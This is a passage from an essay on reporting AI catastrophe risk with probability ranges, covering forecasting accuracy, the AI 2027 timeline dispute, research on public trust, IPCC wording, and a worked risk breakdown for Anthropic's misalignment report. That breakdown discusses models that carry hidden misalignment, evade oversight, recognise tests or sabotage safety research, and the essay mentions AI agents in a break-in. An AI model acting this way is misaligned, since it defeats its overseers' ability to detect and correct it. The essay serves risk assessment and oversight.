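| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

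Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The average figures favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

The AI experts' better scores may owe something to a general enthusiasm among specialists for their own field. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but they were right only about AI. Climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters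 expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

On the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individually they did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to beat the trend formula. The institute notes that the formulas had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change formula will have the same advantage on questions about catastrophe, because it will be right every year until a catastrophe happens.

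The correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risk was close to zero for every risk the institute examined. Weighting people by accuracy would therefore not have changed the group's estimate of extinction risk much. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and includes more about AI. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

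Other panels have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts, with ranges, of four benchmark results for the following summer. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH they expected the best system to score about 13%, and it scored 50%. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Bridget Williams and colleagues (2025) asked biology and biosecurity specialists and superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most did not expect it before 2030. When the researchers arranged the comparison, they found that a model released in April 2025 had already done it.

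This miss matters more than the others because the same experts had estimated how much the risk would rise if AI reached that level. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached it. AI did so within months of their answers, so by their own estimates the risk was soon 1.5%. A wider range around 0.3% would have helped only if it had allowed for AI getting there years sooner than they expected.

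### The chance that the calculation is wrong

In the failures so far, the ranges covered variation within a model, but the outcome came from something the model held fixed, such as death rates. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study is the standard example from catastrophic risk. It put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in each direction, or a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

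A review panel chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low. But it was "certain that the error bands are understated", though it couldn't say by how much. It blamed thin data, poor statistics and inconsistent treatment of uncertainty across stages of the calculation. It also thought the study had dealt poorly with fires and earthquakes, which can disable several safety systems at once. In 1975 a cable fire started by a worker's candle had disabled several at Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama.

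The later accident record gives a rough check on the study's range. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had three major accidents with melted cores, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The study's central estimate implies 0.7 such accidents in that time, and the top of its range implies 3.6. This isn't a fair test, because the study covered only two American reactors, but the true rate for the world seems to have been near the top of the range. The panel was probably right that the study understated its uncertainty, even though the range may have contained the true rate.

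Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a general way to allow for such mistakes in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They had in mind the argument over whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. A calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound, so the full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

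Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the calculated figure. A more precise calculation would barely change that total. It would help if a second team reached the same answer by a different method, because that would make a flaw less likely.

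In 1954 American weapon designers predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would produce an explosion of four to eight megatons. It produced 15 because one form of the lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would not react, took part in the reaction.

The formula matters most for low estimates. Suppose a developer calculates a 0.01% risk from a model, with a 90% range from 0.001% to 0.1%, but its safety argument has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, in which case the risk is 2%. The full risk is then about 0.11%, above the top of the developer's range. If a forecaster starts at 10% and has the same 5% chance of error, with a risk of 20% in that case, the total rises only to 10.5%.

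The weak point is the estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. Any calculation might be wrong, including one that shows a new kettle won't destroy the world, but the kettle would still be as harmless as other kettles if that calculation were flawed. An analyst needs an independent estimate of the danger when the argument fails. For particle collisions there was a little evidence, because cosmic rays strike the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce. For AI, most of the disagreement about the risk is about this estimate.

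### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes AI systems that automate AI research and then escape human control. Eli Lifland and colleagues supported its timing with a Monte Carlo simulation of when a "superhuman coder" would appear, an AI that does the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply. The simulation produced a range of dates, which can be tested in a way that a range of probabilities cannot.

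One version of the simulation extended a trend METR had measured in the length of tasks AI can complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. That length had been doubling every few months. In many of the simulated futures, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. A pseudonymous physicist criticized this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months in total. Task length therefore becomes infinite within five years, whether AI can now complete an hour of work or only a second. In those futures, the result depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve.

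The simulation drew the doubling time and other inputs at random, so it produced a wide range that looked careful. The critic argued that this range covered uncertainty about the inputs but very little uncertainty about the curve. The critic also said that the curve did not fit AI's past progress well, and that a graph the group had circulated did not show the curve used in the simulation.

In a detailed reply, Lifland accepted some of the errors, including the misleading graph, and said that correcting the model moved its dates somewhat later. He defended the accelerating curve by arguing that people can work on projects of any length, so an AI that fully matches people would have no limit on task length, and the doublings must speed up at some point to get there. This supports eventual acceleration, but it doesn't show that acceleration has already begun or that 10% is the right amount.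 Lifland also argued that a rough model is better than intuition alone, and pointed out that his group had not relied only on the simulation. His own overall forecast had a median of 2030, later than the 2027 and 2028 he got from the two versions of the model, partly to allow for things they left out.

In December 2025 the group published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one. The change came mainly from different assumptions about how much AI would speed up research before full automation. Lifland's earlier adjustment by hand was about as large as this change, which took eight months of further modelling.

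## How readers respond to ranges, single numbers and words

Readers may misread a range or stop trusting its author, even when the range contains the true value as often as it should. Psychologists have tested how the public reacts to ranges, single numbers and words, mostly using official statistics and forecasts of weather and climate.

### Trust in the number and its author

Scientists and officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested this. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a central figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000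 to 1,555,000. The third group read a warning that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

Average trust in the figure, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.5 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the warning. The table pools the four online experiments and shows the change in average trust divided by the standard deviation between people. By convention, 0.2 is a small change and 0.8 is a large one.

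| Added to the central figure | Change in trust in the figure | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| A warning in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

How the range was presented also affected trust. In the third experiment, 1,200 people read that unemployment had fallen. Giving the fall as "by 116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not measurably reduce trust in the number, but giving it as "by between 17,000 and 215,000", with no central figure, did. The word "estimated" had no effect, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty. In the last experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website answered questions about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" did not measurably reduce their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

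These results held up in a larger study during the pandemic. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a warning in words lowered it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the people who produced the number. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, adding a range of 371 to 1,081 to a forecast of 591 deaths a day for the following week did not measurably reduce trust.

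Trust may also have survived because readers did not take the range as a sign of greater uncertainty. In the British study, people who saw a range rated the number no more uncertain than people who saw the number alone. In an earlier experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. A developer that widened its range to reflect new doubts could therefore not assume that readers would notice.

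Averages can also hide some readers' negative reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Neither of the two large studies found that a range increased trust on average.

Most of this work concerns ranges around quantities. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, tested ranges around a probability, which is closer to what an AI developer would publish. Participants who judged a forecast in hindsight tended to blame the forecaster less and find the source more credible if the forecast had included a range. This helps honest forecasters, but it also gives companies a selfish reason to publish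 wide ranges. In one of the studies, participants found a range more useful when the probability was high and a single number more useful when it was low, which is where most developers would put their own risks.

The reason for the uncertainty may also matter. Rude (2023) predicted that experts who give ranges lose credibility on questions that seem knowable and gain it on questions that seem random. That would be a problem for AI forecasters, who are uncertain mostly because they lack knowledge. However, van der Bles and colleagues asked about facts that someone could in principle know, and found almost no loss of trust in the source.

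### Decisions with and without probabilities

Readers may trust a forecast and still act on it badly. For the thesis *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, written under the psychologist Susan Joslyn, LeClerc (2014) had 304 students play the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 120 winter days, they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting saves money on average if the chance of freezing is above one in six, or about 17%.

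Players who saw only the expected temperature did $330 a day worse, on average, than they would have with the best possible choices. Adding the chance of frost, such as 20%, reduced the shortfall to $223, and phrasing it as "20 out of 100 days like this" reduced it to $205. Another group saw a computer's recommendation on whether to salt. Players who followed every recommendation would have had no shortfall, because each was the best choice given the probabilities. The group's actual shortfall was $293, not significantly better than with the temperature alone. A rating such as "very low" resembles the recommendation because it gives readers a verdict without the probability behind it.

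These figures come from players who began with fairly accurate forecasts. Players who began with inaccurate ones gained no advantage from seeing probabilities. All players also learned the actual temperature after every decision, and nobody can practise that way on AI catastrophes.

Probabilities also led players to salt too little when the chance of frost was between 17% and 23%, just high enough to make salting worthwhile. In that range, players who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only the temperature. LeClerc investigated this with 286 students and a rarer danger, a night at 0°F (−18°C) or below. Special salt cost $2,000 and prevented a $12,000 penalty, so using it was again worthwhile above a chance of about 17%. Some players saw the probability, and others saw how many times higher the odds were than on a typical winter night.

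| Chance of 0°F or below | Special salt worthwhile? | Bought it after seeing temperature only | After seeing the probability too | After seeing the multiple of normal odds too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | Yes | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | Yes | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | Yes | 83% | 29% | 91% |

At a 24% chance, more than four in five of those who saw the probability left the roads unprotected. They may have thought mainly that the cold probably wouldn't come. Those who saw the chance as a multiple of the normal odds protected the roads far more often, including at 10%, when doing so wasted money. Each percentage comes from only about 24 people making one decision each, but the differences are large.

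The same thing could happen with a developer's estimate of 0.5% a year, which many people might dismiss even though it is high enough to justify expensive safeguards. "Five times last year's risk" would get more attention, but it means little to readers who don't know last year's figure. Publishing the annual estimate and the comparison together, along with the size of the possible loss, seems better than publishing either alone.

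Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reported that numerical probabilities also benefit people without higher education. But the review of uncertainty research describes small focus groups in which a confidence interval around the benefit of breast cancer screening confused less-educated women and lowered their trust, while better-educated women were more accepting of it.

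### What readers imagine inside a range

A range doesn't show which values inside it are more likely, so readers have to guess. In three studies, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015, *At Home on the Range?*) found that these guesses varied widely, both for ranges of outcomes and for ranges of probabilities. People who were good with numbers were more likely to imagine something like a bell curve, with the middle most likely. Including a best estimate in the range also made people more likely to read it this way, and simple graphics reduced the differences between readers. But in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, highly numerate participants were more likely to treat all values in the range as about equally likely, though their estimates were more accurate overall.

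Readers who assume a bell curve or an even spread would misjudge the median of a typical AI estimate. Suppose a forecaster's 90% range is 0.1% to 10%, with the same skewed shape as the insurer's storm losses, so that the median is 1%. These readers would put the median at about 5%, five times too high, even though they interpreted the range as most textbooks teach. Stating the median along with the range would prevent this mistake.

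Readers can also favour the end of a range that suits their views. In *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) found in two studies that people's worldviews affected how they thought probability was distributed within an ambiguous range. According to Van der Bles and colleagues, the studies covered climate change and American gun laws. The effect remained after controlling for numeracy and reasoning ability, but it weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

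By contrast, van der Bles and colleagues found no sign of motivated reading in an experiment on migration with 1,050 British adults. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less from the start, but adding a range affected them no differently from anyone else. The two results are compatible because this experiment asked how much people trusted the number, while the other study asked where in the range they thought the truth lay. The migration text also included a central figure, which leaves readers less room to choose a value that suits their views. If a report gives only "0.1% to 10%", an AI sceptic can remember and cite 0.1%, while a worried reader can do the same with 10%.

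### The climate panel's defined words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, assigns probability ranges to the words it uses for uncertainty. "Likely" means above 66% and "exceptionally unlikely" means below 1%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the words this way. They showed 223 people in Illinois sentences based on the 2007 report and asked for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability its authors meant. The table gives the share of readers whose whole range fell within the official definition.

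| Term | IPCC definition | Readers without the definitions | Readers who could look up the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 5% | 8% |

This is a strict test, since one bound outside the definition counts as a failure. But about half of the readers put even the lowest plausible value for "very unlikely" above 10%, whether or not they had the definitions. Awkward wording probably doesn't explain this result. Some sentences were double negatives, such as "very unlikely" that heatwaves "will not" become more frequent, but readers gave similar answers for other sentences with the same term.

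Readers understand probability terms better when the numbers are printed beside the words than when the terms are defined elsewhere. A later study by Budescu and colleagues covered about 10,000 people in 24 countries. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of readers interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, and 40% did when they had the numerical probabilities, so most still misread the terms even with the numbers. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and that adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

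Defining a probability word numerically doesn't remove its other effects on readers. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought scientists agreed less about an outcome when it was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability". In the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025), Juanchich warns that communities must not ignore a 20% chance of extreme sea-level rise, which counts as "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale.

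The IPCC also has a separate scale for confidence, with five levels from "very low" to "very high". The panel bases the level on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. In its 2021 report, the panel gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres for sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. It added, with "low confidence", that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists don't understand the ice sheets well enough. This let the panel give policymakers the worst case without estimating its probability.

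### Borrowing the scale for AI

In *AIS terminology proposal*, Egg Syntax (2024) suggested that AI safety writers adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms, especially when writing for the public. Climate scientists have used defined terms in a controversial field since the 1990s, and one shared scale is easier to learn than several. Egg Syntax thought plain numbers are often better still, and meant the scale for cases where words seem more natural.

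The proposal would improve on undefined ratings. If Anthropic had to choose between "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely", outsiders would at least know whether it meant below 10% or below 1%. At present, readers may disagree about what "very low" means as widely as they do about other undefined phrases. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* cites a survey in which respondents took "distinct possibility" to mean anything from 21% to 84%. An American national security adviser used the phrase just before Russia invaded Ukraine.

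We can't tell from the experiments what readers take "very low" to mean in an AI risk report. If a developer means one in a thousand and readers interpret the phrase as closer to the middle of the probability scale, as Budescu's readers did with "very unlikely", they will imagine a far higher risk than the developer meant. Others may treat it as zero. Climate scientists use "very low" to describe a level of confidence, so it is an especially poor label for likelihood.

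Egg Syntax acknowledged a more serious objection, that the scale is too coarse for very small risks. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything below 1%, so a yearly catastrophe risk of one in 200 gets the same label as a risk of one in a million. If Anthropic's "low" and "very low" both mean less than 1%, they would also share a label on the IPCC's scale, and the report would not show August's change of rating. Egg Syntax proposed using numbers for such extremes, which in practice would mean using them for most of a developer's risk report.

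Another option is to invent more terms. European medicine leaflets already define "rare" side effects as affecting between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people, and "very rare" ones as affecting fewer than 1 in 10,000. But Budescu's results suggest that readers would need the numbers beside these words too. A commenter on the *AIS terminology proposal* similarly suggested putting the probability in brackets after each term so that nobody has to look up a definition.

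The IPCC's terms also overlap. "Unlikely" covers everything from 0% to 33%, so an event with a probability of 0.01% is both "unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". A developer could truthfully call almost any risk "unlikely", and readers wouldn't know how far below 33% it was. The term can also change with the time span. A yearly risk of 0.5% is "exceptionally unlikely" for one year, but over thirty years it comes to 14%, which is "unlikely".

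The meaning of the IPCC's likelihood terms is less settled than the table suggests. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier points out that the panel calculates likelihoods with both frequentist and Bayesian statistics, so the terms can't always mean a frequency or always mean a degree of belief. AI developers would mostly be reporting degrees of belief, and should say so.

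### What rounding loses

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested whether precise probabilities contain more information than broad categories, using 888,328 forecasts of world events such as elections and conflicts. They replaced each forecast with a single value for its category. The categories matched common phrases, including those recommended to American intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals, which is evidence against the argument, sometimes made by people who prefer words, that precise numbers for such uncertain events add no information.

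This finding doesn't automatically transfer to AI catastrophe. Those forecasters answered questions that resolved, so the researchers could show that their finer distinctions improved accuracy. Nobody can show that for the difference between a 0.1% and a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. But the usual score, which is based on squared error, would greatly understate the harm that rounding very small risks can do. If the true risk is 0.1% and rounding turns it into 0.5%, the expected squared error rises by only 0.000016, although an insurer would charge five times as much.

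The study makes a much stronger case against vague words than against ranges. Rounding 0.1% to "exceptionally unlikely" discards the forecaster's best estimate. Writing "0.1%, with a 90% range from 0.01% to 2%" keeps that estimate and shows how unsure the forecaster is. A range without a central number does lose information, because it works like a broad category of the author's own making. This is consistent with the trust experiments, where ranges did the least harm when they appeared beside a central number.

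### Wider ranges and less trusted authors

AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, written for people interested in AI forecasting, concluded from the work of van der Bles and colleagues that "numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine". That is a fair summary for the statistics they tested, but in most of their texts the top of the range was less than twice the bottom, and in Kerr's forecast of deaths it was about three times. An honest range for AI catastrophe might run from 0.01% to 10%, where the top is a thousand times the bottom. Readers might reasonably conclude that the author knows almost nothing, or feel free to keep believing whatever they already did.

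Participants were also mostly judging numbers from civil servants, statisticians or unnamed experts, and the BBC's readers rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.3 out of 7 on average. An AI developer profits from the product whose risk it is estimating. Readers may see its wide range as candour or as a way to avoid blame, and they may distrust a narrow range more than they would if it came from a statistics office. The most important readers of a developer's risk report, such as regulators and journalists, may also respond quite differently from students or paid volunteers.

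Researchers could test much of this by describing the same AI risk to different groups as "very low", as 0.1%, or as 0.1% with a range from 0.01% to 3%. Half of the texts would attribute the assessment to a developer and half to an independent reviewer. Readers would then say what probability they thought the author meant and which safeguards they would require. Van der Bles and colleagues paid £1.20 per person for their first three experiments. At that rate, 1,200 participants would cost £1,440.

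## What a developer's risk report with ranges would contain

Anthropic's August 2026 report already has much of the structure needed for a calculation with ranges. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It divides that harm by source, breaks each part into factors, and rates the factors in words. If each factor had a range instead, readers could calculate a distribution for the total harm and see which factor matters most.

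### Anthropic's breakdown

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is what staff have reason to believe exists. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for training and testing to miss. Anthropic worries that a severe form of either of the last two might exist undiscovered.

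For each kind, the expected harm is the product of three factors:

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

Mowshowitz called this an accounting identity, which is correct by definition but helps only "if you could measure these things". Anthropic makes the following claims about the factors:

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | Harm if it occurs | Do safeguards stop the harm? |
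|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No separate rating | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is "low" | Covered by the same rating | "Likely" |

Readers can't multiply "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely" to get an expected harm. Suppose "very unlikely" means below 10%, as it does for the IPCC, and "somewhat likely" means that safeguards stop at least half of the harm. The expected harm from pervasive misalignment could then be anything from zero to 5% of the harm from a full catastrophe, and most readers would not call 5% "low".

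Anthropic's breakdown also covers deliberately engineered misalignment, which it rates as "low", and harm by any route not on its list of eight. The list includes sabotaging safety research and undermining decisions within governments, and Anthropic considers it sufficient. Mowshowitz replied that safeguards against the eight listed dangers are little evidence of protection against unlisted ones, because staff designed the safeguards with those eight in mind. Outsiders could test this by writing new routes after the safeguards are in place and checking how many the safeguards would block.

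### Defining the event

A range must give the probability of an event that outsiders could recognise. One possible definition of a catastrophe comes from SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A developer could choose a much larger event, such as a million deaths, but its estimate would then be far lower, and readers should not compare it with an estimate based on SB 53's definition.

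Timing is harder to define. A model might tamper with safety research in 2026 and cause no visible damage until a company relies on that research in 2030. Liability insurers have the same problem with products such as asbestos, which made people ill decades after exposure. They often assign the loss to the year of exposure. A developer could likewise count acts by its current models over the next twelve months that lead to a catastrophe within ten years.

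The definition should also not depend on a model's motives. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic concentrates on intentional harm, when most of the damage in the events around the Hugging Face break-in was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. A definition based on deaths or costs covers both intentional and incidental harm.

### A worked example

The inputs below are invented and are not estimates for any real model. Each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The last column shows each input's share of the total spread on that scale.

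| Input | Illustrative 90% range | Median | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden fault:** chance that the models have a severe misalignment nobody has found | 0.1% to 10% | 1% | 56% |
| **Added danger:** increase in the chance of a catastrophe if nothing stopped them | 1% to 30% | 5.5% | 30% |
| **Unstopped share:** part of that danger that safeguards fail to remove | 5% to 50% | 16% | 14% |

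With these curves, exact arithmetic gives nearly the same answer as a Monte Carlo simulation. The result depends heavily on whether the inputs are independent or move together:

| Risk of catastrophe | Independent inputs | Fully dependent inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.009% | 0.009% |
| Mean | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| 90% range | 0.0004% to 0.19% | 0.00005% to 1.5% |

The mean for dependent inputs depends on capping each input at 100%. Without the cap, the mean would be 1.2%, because the curves include impossible values above 100% in the far tail. A developer should check for this, because a formula that works well in the middle of a distribution can give impossible values in the tail, which matters most.

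Full dependence is an extreme assumption, but Anthropic's argument gives a reason to expect some dependence. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A model that could hide its reasoning would be both more likely to have an undiscovered fault and harder to stop.

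A developer can include this shared premise in the calculation. Suppose the premise has a 90% chance of holding, and the inputs are independent if it does. If it fails, all three inputs are at the top of their ranges and the risk is 10% × 30% × 50%, or 1.5%. The overall mean is then about 0.2%, four times the figure for independent inputs, and more than three quarters of it comes from the case where the premise fails. Readers can argue about the 10% chance that the premise fails more easily than about a correlation coefficient.

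The breakdown also shows where research would help most. If new tests narrowed the hidden-fault range from a hundredfold to a tenfold spread around the same median, the top of the independent range would fall from 0.19% to 0.09% and the mean would halve. Learning that the unstopped share is exactly its median, 16%, would lower the top only to 0.15%. Anthropic already lists four limitations of its analysis, including sudden changes in models as they grow and models recognising tests more often than staff believe. It could add what the mean would be if each concern proved correct.

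A developer can add the expected harms from the three kinds of misalignment, from engineered misalignment and from unlisted routes, whether or not they are independent. Adding their 95th percentiles does not generally give the 95th percentile of the total harm. Unlisted routes need an allowance set by judgement, preferably by people who did not write the list.

### Dissent and new evidence

Anthropic has already published one dissenting view, from the Claude model that spent 24 minutes reviewing the draft. The model wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident, The Next Web reported. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair. It did not publish the separate estimates of the senior people who disagreed about the rating.

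Those people could each write down a mean and a range before discussing them, and the report could print the results without names. Suppose five reviewers give means of 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.2% and 2%. The average is about 0.46%, but one reviewer's estimate accounts for about 88% of it. Readers could then ask what that reviewer knows or assumes that the others don't.

A developer should also state in advance what would change its estimate. In the example, if staff found a severe hidden fault, the chance that one exists would become 100%, and the mean risk would rise from 0.05% to 1.9% until they repaired it or restricted the model. If testers planted faults and the safeguards caught nearly all of them, the unstopped share would fall, lowering the risk estimate, although planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones.

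Anthropic's CoBench could be a signal of this kind for automated research. It tests whether models can diagnose technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. If Anthropic published a forecast range for the next model's score, readers could see how soon it expects to reach that point.

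A complete entry for misalignment could fit on one page:

| Part | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An act by a current model in the next twelve months that leads to more than a million deaths within ten years |
| Conditions | Present safeguards and present levels of access |
| Mean | 0.25%, including 0.05% for unlisted routes |
| 90% range before that allowance | 0.0004% to 1.5% |
| Largest source of spread | Whether the models have a severe hidden fault |
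| Dependence | 10% chance that the models can evade oversight, which would put every input at the top of its range |
| Dissent | Five reviewers' means, from 0.01% to 2% |
| Would raise the estimate | Discovery of a hidden fault, or evidence of covert capabilities |
| Would lower the estimate | Outside testers repeatedly fail to get planted faults past the safeguards |

### How much analysis each risk deserves

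A developer does not need a page like this for every danger. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels of treating uncertainty, from identifying a hazard to showing the uncertainty about a whole probability distribution. The higher levels take more time and judgement. The AI examples in the table are possible applications and do not come from the paper.

| Level | What the analyst provides | Possible use by an AI developer |
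|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evidence that a hazard exists | A newly suggested way for models to cause harm |
| 1 | The worst case, without a probability | AI research that speeds up a thousandfold |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | Weapons risk from a gap in the safeguards |
| 3 | A best estimate | Yearly cost of routine coding errors |
| 4 | One curve of possible losses and their chances | Break-ins by AI agents, once companies log them consistently |
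| 5 | Several curves, showing doubt about the curve itself | Misalignment in high-stakes settings |

For a single defined catastrophe, a loss curve reduces to one probability. Level 5 then means giving a distribution over that probability (a second-order distribution), as in the worked example.

The level of analysis should depend on the decision the developer faces. *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013), from the National Academies, advises regulators to identify their possible actions first and then plan the uncertainty analysis around them. Suppose a developer will restrict a model if the yearly risk is above 0.1%. If even a generous upper bound is 0.02%, the developer can stop at level 2. If the lowest plausible value is 1%, it should restrict the model without spending months on a distribution. The full analysis is worth doing when plausible values fall on both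 sides of 0.1%.

Upper bounds still need outside scrutiny, since the people who set them may have overlooked something, as Anthropic did with the contractor platforms. For weapons risk, publishing a detailed list of factors could also show an attacker where the safeguards are weakest. A developer could instead publish only the bound and show the full calculation to a regulator or a cleared reviewer.

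A developer cannot yet give a credible probability distribution for the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic wrote that its staff had no consensus on how likely the feared effects are. In the most acute scenario it described, AI progress speeds up until one year brings the equivalent of a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold increase in resources. That range measures the size of the event, and Anthropic gave no probability for it. For this risk, describing a scenario and its early-warning signs is more honest than giving a percentage calculated from inputs the staff disagree on.

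### Comparing the result with a threshold

Suppose a developer has promised to keep the yearly risk below 0.1%. In the example with independent inputs, the median is less than a tenth of that limit, the mean is half of it, and the 95th percentile is almost twice it. The developer has kept its promise if the limit applies to the median or the mean, but not if it applies to the 95th percentile.

The mean is a better choice than the median because it would rise if the range widened. The median can stay the same, as with the insurer's storms, so a developer could become much less sure about its safeguards and still pass. The mean is also the right figure for weighing expected harm against expected benefits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on changes to licensed reactors is to compare the mean frequency of core damage with a numerical guideline, and then consider whether uncertainty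 could change the decision.

The 95th percentile gives a margin of safety against overconfident authors. It is especially useful when waiting has few downsides and more testing would soon narrow the range. But a developer that must keep its 95th percentile below a limit has a strong reason to publish narrow ranges. A sensible compromise would require a mean below the limit before release, and further tests or tighter access if the 95th percentile is above the limit. The example would pass on the mean, but it has about a 10% chance that the true risk exceeds 0.1%, so the developer would need to do further tests or tighten access.

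The limit has to come from outside the calculation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.02%. The example's mean of 0.05% is two and a half times that, and the event would kill at least a million people. Each company's limit also has to take into account how many companies there are. If five developers each run a 0.1% risk every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 5%.

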